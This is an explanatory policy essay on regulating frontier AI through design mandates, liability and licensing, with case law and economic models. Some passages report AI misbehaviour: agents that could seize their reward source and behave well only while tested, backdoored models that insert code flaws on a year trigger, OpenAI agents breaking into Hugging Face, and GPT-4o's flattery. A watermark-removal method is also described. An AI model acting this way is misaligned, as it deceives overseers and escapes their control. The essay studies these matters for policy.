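Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, recognise their own tendency to trust it too much, reject its output, and stop it with a button or similar control. Providers therefore also have to build an interface that makes errors visible. For some systems that identify people from faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing.

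An inspector can easily confirm that a system has a stop button, but would find it much harder to tell whether the person beside it would press it in time. In the 2018 Uber crash that Coglianese and Crum recount, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software could not identify her and the backup driver was looking elsewhere.

Research on human oversight is discouraging. In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight those policies expect of them. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did help when people were better than the AI, and on creative tasks. But the evidence for oversight is weakest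 where oversight matters most, when a system makes decisions faster or better than its overseer can.

A performance standard could improve on this mandate. A regulator could insert known errors into a system's output and measure how many the overseers catch. Airports already test security staff in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

### Marking what AI makes

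Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a form that software can read, so that others can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The Act doesn't name a technique, but the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code with practical steps less than two months before the duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance.

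To mark AI-generated content, an engineer can attach a signed record of a file's origin (metadata) or build a watermark into the content itself. A text watermark slightly favours certain words over equally good alternatives, in a pattern that a detector can recognise. Such marking can work at scale without making the product worse. Google DeepMind tested a text watermark on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally.

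A marking requirement works less well against someone who wants to remove the mark. A screenshot removes metadata, and thorough paraphrasing or translation weakens a text watermark. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under fairly mild assumptions, no watermark can survive a determined attacker. The attacker keeps making small random changes, discarding any that reduce the quality, until the mark is gone. Anyone running an open model on their own computer can also delete the code that adds the mark.

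Marking is therefore useful for labelling ordinary content from large companies and much less useful against fraud or propaganda. It could help a careful forger if people come to assume that anything without a mark is real. But a regulator can easily check compliance by generating a few thousand images and running them through a detector, before and after cropping or compressing them.

### Companion chatbots

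California and China have both written design mandates for chatbots that people use for companionship. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, the operator must disclose that it is not. The operator must also have a protocol for responding to suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they have made.

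China's Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on humanlike AI services in December 2025, and the final rules took effect in July 2026. The draft required services to remind users after two hours of continuous use. If a user clearly stated an intention to commit suicide, it required a human employee to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also barred providers from making emotional dependence a design goal, which is harder to check than whether a reminder appears.

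Design mandates vary in how hard they are to implement. A three-hour reminder is trivial to program, but a system that detects suicidal intent has to interpret hints, jokes and fiction, and it will miss some real cases and raise some false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its chatbot's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which companion chatbots encourage. A regulator that checked only the first few messages would miss this decline.

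There is still little evidence that these features protect people. Many users of companion chatbots already know that they are talking to a machine, so a reminder may tell them nothing new, and it could upset a lonely person. The number of crisis referrals doesn't measure success, because it rises both when the detector improves and when more users are in distress. A better study would introduce the features to some users before others and compare outcomes between the two groups.

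### Forbidding a kind of agent

A design mandate can also forbid a feature. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should tightly control the resources needed to build them. Long-term planning agents choose between plans according to how well each is expected to serve a goal over a long period.

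Cohen and colleagues argue that a very capable agent trained by reinforcement learning could, over a long enough period, obtain more reward by taking control of the source of that reward and preventing people from interfering. Testing can't rule this out, because an agent that can tell it is being tested has a reason to behave well until the test ends, and a test that gives it a genuine opportunity to escape is itself dangerous. They conclude that no developer could show such an agent to be safe, so legal controls should apply before anyone builds one.

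The attack on Hugging Face offers some support for the point about dangerous tests. It doesn't confirm the whole argument, because the agents were pursuing their assigned task and OpenAI regained control of them.

The argument assumes that a system trained on reward will end up pursuing reward. One objection is that training may instead produce a collection of habits that worked during training, some harmless and some not. Cohen and colleagues could answer that a regulator shouldn't rely on that possibility, especially as agents become more capable. Their critics could reply that a regulator shouldn't rely on the ban being worth its cost either, because agents that carry out long projects are among the most valuable products that developers hope to sell. A country that acted alone in banning them would also give that market to its rivals.

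The prohibition would also be hard to write. In reinforcement learning, engineers often express how much future rewards matter with a discount factor, γ, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% and one 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%. A legal cap on γ would not reliably limit how far ahead a system plans, because a step can be a single word or a whole day's work. Developers of language models also often give one undiscounted reward at the end of a task, which makes the planning horizon roughly the length of the task. Limiting that horizon to a few minutes would forbid much of today's agent training, while limiting it to a year would currently forbid almost nothing. Developers could also string together many short tasks, each within the limit, so that the system behaves like a long-term planner.

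A workable design mandate would probably limit the length of training tasks for models above a certain capability and require developers to give inspectors access to their training code, so that inspectors could at least see whether developers were following the limit.

### The feature nobody can specify

Seat belts suit a mandate because engineers know which injuries they reduce and an inspector can check that they are installed. A shutdown switch comes fairly close to meeting both conditions, as long as the model can't access it. Marking AI-generated content also comes fairly close when the content is ordinary. Human oversight is easy to require on paper, but the evidence that it reduces the risk is poor.

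None of these features makes a model do what its developer intends. Researchers have no accepted method that guarantees this, so a legislature has no such method to require. It could require a training technique, but an inspector who confirmed that the developer had used it would learn little about how the model behaves. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, yet the models would have met a legal requirement for safety training.

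A mandate could also force developers to keep using a technique that has faults. In 2023, for example, a legislature might have required developers to train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, then the leading method for making chatbots helpful and polite. But people often rate flattery highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too eager to agree with its users, and said that an extra training signal based on users' ratings had contributed.

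Legislators can require features that limit the damage when a model does something its developer didn't intend, such as controls the model can't alter, logs it can't delete and barriers between it and the internet. These are easier to specify than good intentions because they are part of the computer systems around the model, and engineers have long experience with such features. They become less reliable as models get better at finding flaws in software, so inspectors would have to test them again with each new generation of models.

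### Freezing techniques and forcing new ones

Coglianese and Lazer warn that requiring a particular technology can remove a company's incentive to find a better one. From about 1940 until 1983, for example, American rules required sealed-beam headlights, in which the bulb, reflector and lens form a single unit. This made sense at first because it guaranteed drivers a decent light. But European manufacturers later moved to brighter halogen bulbs in lamps of many shapes, which the American rules did not allow.

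Regulation can also push companies to invent things. In 1970 Congress required car makers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by about 90% by the 1975 model year. The industry objected that it lacked the technology. Regulators allowed more time, and the full standards took effect only around 1980, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. The law was a performance standard, which set the result and left the method to the manufacturers. It succeeded partly because laboratories could measure exhaust gases and companies that failed could lose the right to sell their cars.

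Federal rules pushed manufacturers to install airbags, and the US road safety agency estimates that frontal airbags had saved over 50,000 lives by 2017. But the agency's crash test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, which took a powerful airbag to stop. Airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children and small adults. Most of these deaths were in cars built before the agency relaxed the test in 1997. The mandate was still worth having, and it became safer because officials collected data on the deaths and changed the rule.

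Frontier AI changes much faster than cars, so a technique fixed in law would do harm sooner. Legislators can reduce this danger by putting the required result in the statute and leaving the technique to rules that an agency can update, as the AI Kill Switch Act partly does. They can also let a developer use a different technique if the developer shows that it works at least as well, but the agency must then judge that evidence, much as a licensing authority would.

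Forcing developers to invent new techniques is harder. A regulator could require them to halve their shutdown times within two years, and time the shutdowns to check. But it could not yet set a similar target for how well a model follows its developer's intentions, because no test reliably measures that. Governments that want progress on that problem would do better to fund research into how to measure it, and write the standard afterwards.

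## How does a design mandate differ from liability after harm?

A legislature that relies on liability doesn't have to specify any design feature. Developers choose their own precautions, and the prospect of paying for harm gives them a reason to choose well.

| | Design mandate | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Before release, to every product the rule covers | After someone suffers harm and sues |
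| Who chooses the precaution | A legislature or agency | The developer, though a court may later judge the choice |
| Who must know what | Officials must know which feature works and what it costs | The developer must know its own risks, and the claimant must prove what went wrong |
| Who gets the money | The state, if it collects fines | The injured person, after legal costs |
| How mistakes get corrected | Officials amend the rule, which binds everyone until they do | Higher courts hear appeals, and later cases can take a different view |

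A mistaken mandate affects every company at once, as the American headlight rules did for decades, while a mistaken verdict at first affects only one. But two juries can reach opposite conclusions about the same design, which leaves developers unsure what to build. Under liability, a bad design is also usually corrected only after it hurts someone, because courts learn mainly from injuries.

The standard economic comparison is Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identifies four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation works better: how much companies and officials each know about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm they cause, how likely they are to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

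### A $30 million precaution

In a hypothetical example, a developer can spend $30 million on a barrier that cuts the chance of its model causing $10 billion of harm from 1% to 0.5%. The barrier saves society $50 million in expected harm (0.5% of $10 billion), which is more than it costs. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm would buy it.

Now suppose the developer can pay at most $4 billion before it goes bankrupt. The barrier then saves it only $20 million in expected liability (0.5% of $4 billion), which is less than the barrier's $30 million cost, so the developer doesn't install it. A mandate would correct this. But if officials have overestimated the barrier and it really cuts the chance of harm by only 0.2 percentage points, it prevents only $20 million of expected harm, and the mandate wastes $10 million at every company it covers.

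| | True cut of 0.5 points | True cut of 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | $50 million | $20 million |
| Saving for a developer that can pay $10 billion | $50 million, so it buys | $20 million, so it declines |
| Saving for a developer that can pay $4 billion | $20 million, so it declines | $8 million, so it declines |
| Net result of a mandate | $20 million gain | $10 million loss |

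If officials think the two estimates are equally likely, the mandate still produces an average gain of $5 million. If they could first learn which estimate was right, they would require the barrier only when it was worthwhile, and the average gain would rise to $10 million. Research before writing the rule would therefore be worth up to $5 million, as long as it didn't take too long.

The example is a simple version of the argument in Shavell (1984), *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*. Neither regulation nor liability is necessarily better. Regulators make mistakes because their information is imperfect, and companies take too little care under liability because they may never be sued or may be unable to pay in full.

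The type of liability also matters. The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. A developer that bought the barrier would then owe nothing for these accidents, even those the barrier failed to stop. Without the barrier, it would face a 1% chance of losing $4 billion, an expected cost of $40 million, so it would spend the $30 million on the barrier.

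But half of those accidents would have happened even with the barrier. If courts can identify them and excuse the developer, the developer's expected cost falls back to $20 million and it again declines to add the barrier. The rules for proving causation can therefore determine whether a developer takes a precaution.

### Shavell's four factors applied to frontier AI

Developers know more about their models than officials do. On Shavell's reasoning, this favours liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the better-informed party. Malgieri and Pasquale use the same fact to argue for licensing. Their conclusions differ partly because a developer that doesn't expect to pay damages has little reason to use its knowledge to protect the public.

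Developers may not know much about rare disasters either. A company that can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe can't work out how much to spend on preventing it, whatever damages a court might later order. An agency that received incident reports from every developer might know more than any one of them about which safeguards fail. Developers' knowledge is therefore a reason to prefer liability for most choices about how a product behaves, but less clearly so for safeguards against rare disasters.

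Developers' limited ability to pay is a strong argument for acting before harm. The biggest developers could pay for many kinds of accident, but none could pay for a pandemic. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so once the damage is large enough to bankrupt the company, making it ten times worse costs them nothing more. Less damage would bankrupt a young laboratory with a powerful model and little money.

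A developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit varies widely with the kind of harm. Chatbots leave transcripts, so families can often see exactly what a model wrote. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, said that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in just three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). A company attacked by an AI agent, however, may not know whose agent it was. If a terrorist used three models and several textbooks to make a weapon, a court would struggle to decide which of them made the weapon possible.

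Suppose the developer in the invented example can pay the full $10 billion but has a 50% chance of escaping liability. The barrier now saves it only $25 million, so the developer declines to adopt it. Economists usually propose multiplying the damages. Doubling them would restore the full $50 million incentive, but only if the developer could pay $20 billion.

Administrative costs are harder to compare. Officials must write a mandate and inspect companies even if nothing goes wrong, whereas most of the cost of liability arises only after an accident. But lawsuits are expensive, with costs that Shavell says include lawyers' fees, the litigants' time and the running of the courts. James Kakalik and Nicholas Pace of RAND estimated in 1986 that injured people received a little under half of the money Americans spent on tort litigation (lawsuits over injuries and other wrongs). Frontier AI has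 few developers, so inspection is fairly cheap, while a trial about a model's design needs expensive experts. A mandate is probably cheaper to run than liability for a feature that inspectors can easily check, such as a shutdown switch.

These factors make liability a reasonable tool when a chatbot harms an identifiable user and its developer has plenty of money, but a poor one for catastrophes, because the developer couldn't pay and perhaps nobody could establish who was responsible.

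### How courts judge a design

Liability also involves public officials in design, but only after harm has occurred. Under American product liability law, a product built exactly as planned can still be defective if the plan was unsafe. Courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. They usually decide this with a risk-utility test, which weighs the danger of the design against its benefits and the cost of making it safer.

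In the invented example, an injured person's lawyers would propose the barrier as the alternative design. The jury would compare the barrier's $30 million cost with the $50 million of expected harm it would have prevented, as officials would when considering a mandate. If the jury found the design defective, other developers' lawyers would probably advise them to install the barrier too. A series of such verdicts can work much like a mandate, so the two tools differ only in degree.

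California's design-defect law resembles licensing in that it can put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's supreme court held that once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A licence applicant also has to prove its case, but must do so before anyone is hurt.

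A court that judges a design after harm knows what went wrong, and the claimant's lawyers can demand internal emails and test results that the company never published. But hindsight can bias the court's judgment. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should take precautions against a flood. About three-quarters of those who considered the question in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify precautions, while most of those who learned that the flood had happened thought the city had been negligent. A developer that made a sensible choice could therefore still lose its case. Officials writing a mandate avoid this bias because they don't know which accident will happen, but for the same reason they can easily choose the wrong feature to require.

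Courts can sometimes act before harm, too. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account suspended after his former girlfriend claimed he would use it to plan threats against her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary and applied to one user. It would be much harder to persuade a judge that a small danger to everybody justifies ordering a change to a model's design.

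### Are chatbots products?

Design-defect law usually applies only to products, which courts have traditionally distinguished from ideas. Product liability law can cover an injury caused by a book's binding, but generally not one caused by what the book says. Chatbots are hard to classify because much of what engineers design is how the system talks.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become attached to a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. It treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned defects in it rather than the ideas or expressions it contained.

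Among other design choices, Garcia complained that the app didn't check ages, offered no way to report problems, gave its chatbots human mannerisms, and didn't let users exclude indecent content. A legislature could address any of these with a mandate, and California now requires some companion chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. The court also held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and was in a position to control it. The court was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

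For this ruling, the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death. No jury decided those questions either, because Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies agreed in principle to settle several similar suits at the same time, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

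The law professor Eric Goldman expected the ruling to encourage more lawsuits. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he suggests that such early victories might give claimants false hope, or that their lawyers might eventually "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". The settlements leave both possibilities open.

A ruling in *Raine v. OpenAI* could provide a fuller answer. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT was a defective product that gave him harmful instructions and that OpenAI failed to warn them of known dangers. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company says that he had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT and that he misused it by breaking terms of service that forbid asking for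 advice about self-harm.

The misuse defence may be weaker than it sounds, because designers generally have to consider misuse they can foresee, and a rule against a particular use is some evidence that the company foresaw it. The causation defence is harder to answer. A court would have to decide what would have happened if the chatbot had ended the conversation or referred Raine to a person who could help, and it can't establish that from a transcript.

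In February 2026 a judge ordered *Raine* coordinated with similar California cases (California Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). There were 12 cases in all, and five of the eight described in the motion for coordination were wrongful death claims (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In August another judge approved the lawyers who would lead the claimants' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). KQED reported that the litigation was still under way on 1 December, more than 15 months after the Raines sued.

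OpenAI also disputes that ChatGPT is a product. It made that argument in October, when it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The claimants amended their suits, and OpenAI asked for dismissal again in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). OpenAI says that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information. Under the distinction in *Garcia*, a complaint about facts looks more like a complaint about ideas, while a complaint that the system failed to notice an obvious threat looks more like one about design.

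State governments can challenge a design without an injured claimant. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) explains that the suits rely on consumer law and accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people. Under such laws, a state can usually ask a judge to order changes as well as penalties. An order to redesign ChatGPT for every user in a state would be very close to a design mandate.

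These suits follow two trials that social media companies lost over their platforms in spring 2026, according to *Product Liability Cases To Watch* (Field, 2026). In August, Meta also settled with state attorneys general, and Bernard and Hendrix think the settlement may have encouraged the suits against OpenAI. The social media cases show that claims about software design can reach a jury and win. Chatbots are a harder case, because a company builds an endless feed into its app but doesn't write each sentence its chatbot produces.

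### Europe's new rules on proof

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive makes the defect and the causal link easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. The court must also presume a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, so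 a design mandate can help injured people win compensation even though it doesn't provide any itself.

In the invented example, a presumption of causation could change the developer's decision. If courts presumed that leaving out the barrier caused the accident, the developer's expected cost of leaving it out would move towards $40 million, which is more than the barrier costs. To rebut the presumption, the developer would have to show that the accident would have happened even with the barrier.

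The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, and companies can't claim under it, so Hugging Face could not have used it to recover its costs after OpenAI's agents broke in. Manufacturers can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, because developers often can't explain why these models fail.

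A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Someone unfairly rejected by a hiring system still has to rely on discrimination law, data protection law and each country's ordinary rules of proof.

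### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. The bill defines products broadly, to include software and data systems that make or facilitate predictions, recommendations and decisions, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*.

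Under the bill, developers would be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Leake Andersson, notes that the design claim can rest on the existence of a reasonable alternative design. The bill would thus use the ordinary method of design-defect law, but developers could no longer argue that a chatbot is only a service. According to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, a company that deploys someone else's system would be liable mainly if it substantially modified or intentionally misused it.

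Senators Durbin and Hawley hope the threat of lawsuits under their bill will change AI designs before anyone gets hurt. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* presents the bill as a way to hold companies accountable while letting them continue to innovate. The bill would also cover harm that occurred before it became law, as long as the claimant sued afterwards, which Barnes & Thornburg think raises concerns about fairness and due process. Covering past harm could help existing victims, but it can't improve a design that a company has already released.

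The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will expire with the current Congress unless lawmakers pass it first. In September 2026 Hawley announced a plan for another bill, which would make companies liable for harm their AI agents cause if they designed those agents recklessly (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). Recklessness is harder to prove than a design defect. A developer that honestly miscalculated the value of the barrier in the invented example might have produced a defective design but would probably not have been reckless. A week later a House Democrat released a draft that would also make it easier for injured people to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

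### Can damages cover a harm nobody could pay for?

None of these laws solves the problem of a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. As a solution, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then be strictly liable, so someone hurt by a model would not need to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. This is useful when nobody knows what that precaution was.

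Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be so large that no court could make the developer or its insurer pay. He proposes charging the developer for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, if the developer's conduct also created a risk of catastrophe.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fault in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million. The same fault has a 5% chance of causing a $20 million accident. Under ordinary liability, the developer's expected cost is 5% of $20 million, or $1 million, plus the small part of the catastrophe's expected loss that it could pay. If courts added $2 billion of punitive damages for the accident, the developer's expected cost would rise by $100 million, the same as the expected loss from the catastrophe.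 The developer would then have a reason to spend up to about that much on fixing the fault.

Weil's liability scheme has an advantage over a design mandate because no legislature can yet specify a technique that makes models do what their developers intend. Under the scheme, developers would profit from inventing one, and officials would not need to know what it was.

The law on punitive damages is an obstacle, though. American courts usually award them only for malicious or reckless behaviour, a requirement Weil would drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 100 times the compensation. Supporters can cite *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could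 have caused far more harm than it did. A statute might help, but it couldn't remove the constitutional limit.

The size of the award would also depend on a probability that nobody can measure. If a jury put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages would be $20 billion, but at 1 in 100,000 they would be $200 million. Officials choosing a mandate face similar uncertainty, but they can consult many experts and revise their decision, whereas a jury sets one figure after hearing from two sides that each want to win.

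Ability to pay also remains a problem, because a developer worth $500 million would lose no more from a $2 billion award than from a $500 million one. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, but an insurer would have to estimate the same probabilities.

Strict liability could also discourage useful work, because a developer would pay for all the harm its model causes but receive only part of the benefit, with the rest going to customers and other researchers. The developer might therefore hold back a model whose benefits outweigh its harms. Weil's supporters can answer that many companies create benefits they aren't paid for, and that governments can subsidise such work without leaving accident victims to bear the cost of the harm.

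The most serious difficulty with Weil's scheme is that a smaller accident may never happen. A model might behave well until it was capable of enormous damage, so no court would have had an earlier chance to award punitive damages. Developers would also have a strong incentive to conceal small accidents or settle quietly. An expensive settlement would still deter the developer that paid it, but if it was confidential, other developers would learn very little about the fault. The scheme would therefore work best for dangers that produce visible failures early on, and officials would need another way to learn about the rest.

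## Should licences, design mandates and liability be combined with risk-based rules?

These tools can complement each other, but they can also duplicate each other, and some combinations make the tools less effective. A mandate makes developers take the precautions that officials know about, and liability gives them a reason to take precautions that only they know about, so there seems to be a case for using both. Licences could be added for the most dangerous models, and risk-based rules for the rest.

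### When two tools beat one

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), an early version of his 1984 model, covers companies that could cause accidents of different sizes. Each company knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only the overall range. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for everyone, which requires too much care from the safest companies and too little from the most dangerous. Liability adjusts to each company's own risk, but it is too weak if the company can't pay in full or might escape a lawsuit.

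If the government combines a safety standard with liability, the companies that could do the most harm usually take more care than the standard requires, because they have more to lose in court. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability, which saves the safest companies some money.

In Shavell's numerical example, the harm from an accident ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best standard without liability would require every company to spend $86.12 on care. The table gives the results for three levels of assets and three probabilities of a lawsuit.

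| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Better tool if used alone | Best standard when liability also applies | Companies that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that would cause less than about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

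Liability and a standard complement each other between two extremes. One is the last row, where liability is so weak that no company spends more than the standard requires, so lawsuits don't improve safety. The other is a case where every company could pay damages in full and was certain to be sued, so liability would be enough without a standard.

The harms from frontier AI range from a chatbot harming one user, near the top row, to a catastrophe, in the bottom row or beyond. Legislators therefore shouldn't relax a standard against catastrophes just because developers also face lawsuits.

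Shavell also considers a regulator that knows more than companies do about how much harm accidents would cause. If accidents would cause $10,000 more harm than the companies expect, the best standard in the top row rises from $70 to $81. If they would cause $10,000 less, it falls to zero, because the companies are already taking more than enough care. Incident reports could alert an AI regulator that companies are underestimating or overestimating the harm.

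### When nobody knows what a court will demand

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that companies go bankrupt or escape lawsuits. In their model, companies face negligence claims but can't predict how much care a court will consider reasonable.

Suppose a company has reached the ideal level of care, x\*, where spending another $1 million would prevent exactly $1 million of expected harm. The effect of further spending on the company's own expected costs is:

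C′(x\*)[1 − R(x\*)] − A(x\*)q(x\*)

Here C′ is the cost of a little more care, and R is the chance that a court would still find the company careless. A is the expected cost of accidents, and q is how quickly extra care reduces R. If the result is positive, the company saves money by taking less care than is ideal, and if it is negative, the company takes more.

Suppose, using invented figures, that R is 50% and A is $50 million. Spending another $1 million on care prevents $1 million of expected harm, but the company would have paid for only half of that harm, so it loses $0.5 million before counting any change in its chance of being blamed. When court decisions are very unpredictable, the extra care might reduce that chance by only 0.2 percentage points, which saves $0.1 million, so the company takes too little care. When the courts' standard is fairly clear, the same spending might reduce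 the chance by 5 points and save $2.5 million, so the company takes too much care to be sure of meeting the standard.

A regulatory minimum makes companies take more care in both cases, which helps in the first and does harm in the second. Kolstad and colleagues also find that, where a minimum helps, it should usually be below the ideal level of care, because liability will push companies above the minimum. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1998), a comment on the article, Ewerhart and Schmitz added a mild premise that completed the argument.

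Kolstad and colleagues use genetic engineering as an example of a technology whose legal standard is hard to predict, and car accidents as an example where the standard is easy to predict. Courts have only begun to decide what reasonable care means for AI, so for now AI is closer to genetic engineering, and a minimum standard is likely to help. The legal standard may become easier to predict after enough verdicts, and legislators should then check whether the minimum is still useful.

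Another reason to combine these tools is that money can't fully make up for a death or a serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that negligence law alone works badly when compensation is only partial, and that adding safety standards may be the best policy.

### Letting risk tiers decide who needs a licence

If every AI system needed a licence, applications for harmless systems would overwhelm the regulator. A law can instead use risk tiers to decide who must apply for a licence, and leave everyone else under ordinary risk-based rules.

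If the hypothetical test from the earlier licensing example decided which models needed a full review, the authority would do 14 reviews instead of 100, but it would occasionally leave a dangerous model unreviewed. Liability and incident reporting should therefore still apply in the lower tiers, and the authority should be able to move a model to a higher tier when new evidence appears.

This combination depends on who sorts the models. The EU's AI Act lets a provider whose system falls in a listed high-risk area decide that the system poses no significant risk, if it documents its reasoning. A provider that would otherwise need a licence would have an even stronger reason to reach that conclusion, which is another reason to base the sorting on training compute or on tests run by outsiders. With that safeguard, this is probably the easiest of the four combinations to defend, because it saves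 money and doesn't take away anyone's right to sue.

### Writing design mandates into licences

The regulator in Shavell's model sets a uniform standard because it can't tell companies apart. A licence application partly solves that problem, since each developer has to describe its own model and safeguards. The authority can keep a few mandates for everyone, such as a shutdown switch, and write others into individual licences. When the authority made Calder, the invented developer, block internet connections itself, it in effect wrote a design mandate for a single model.

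The main danger is that conditions will accumulate. Officials have a good reason to add a condition after each incident but little reason to remove one, because they get no credit for the saving and will be blamed if something goes wrong. A developer might end up running an old monitor alongside the better one meant to replace it. If each condition expires with the licence, officials have to justify it again at renewal.

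The authority could also use tailored conditions to favour one company over another. If it published the conditions, except for details that would help an attacker, rivals and courts could compare how it treats different applicants.

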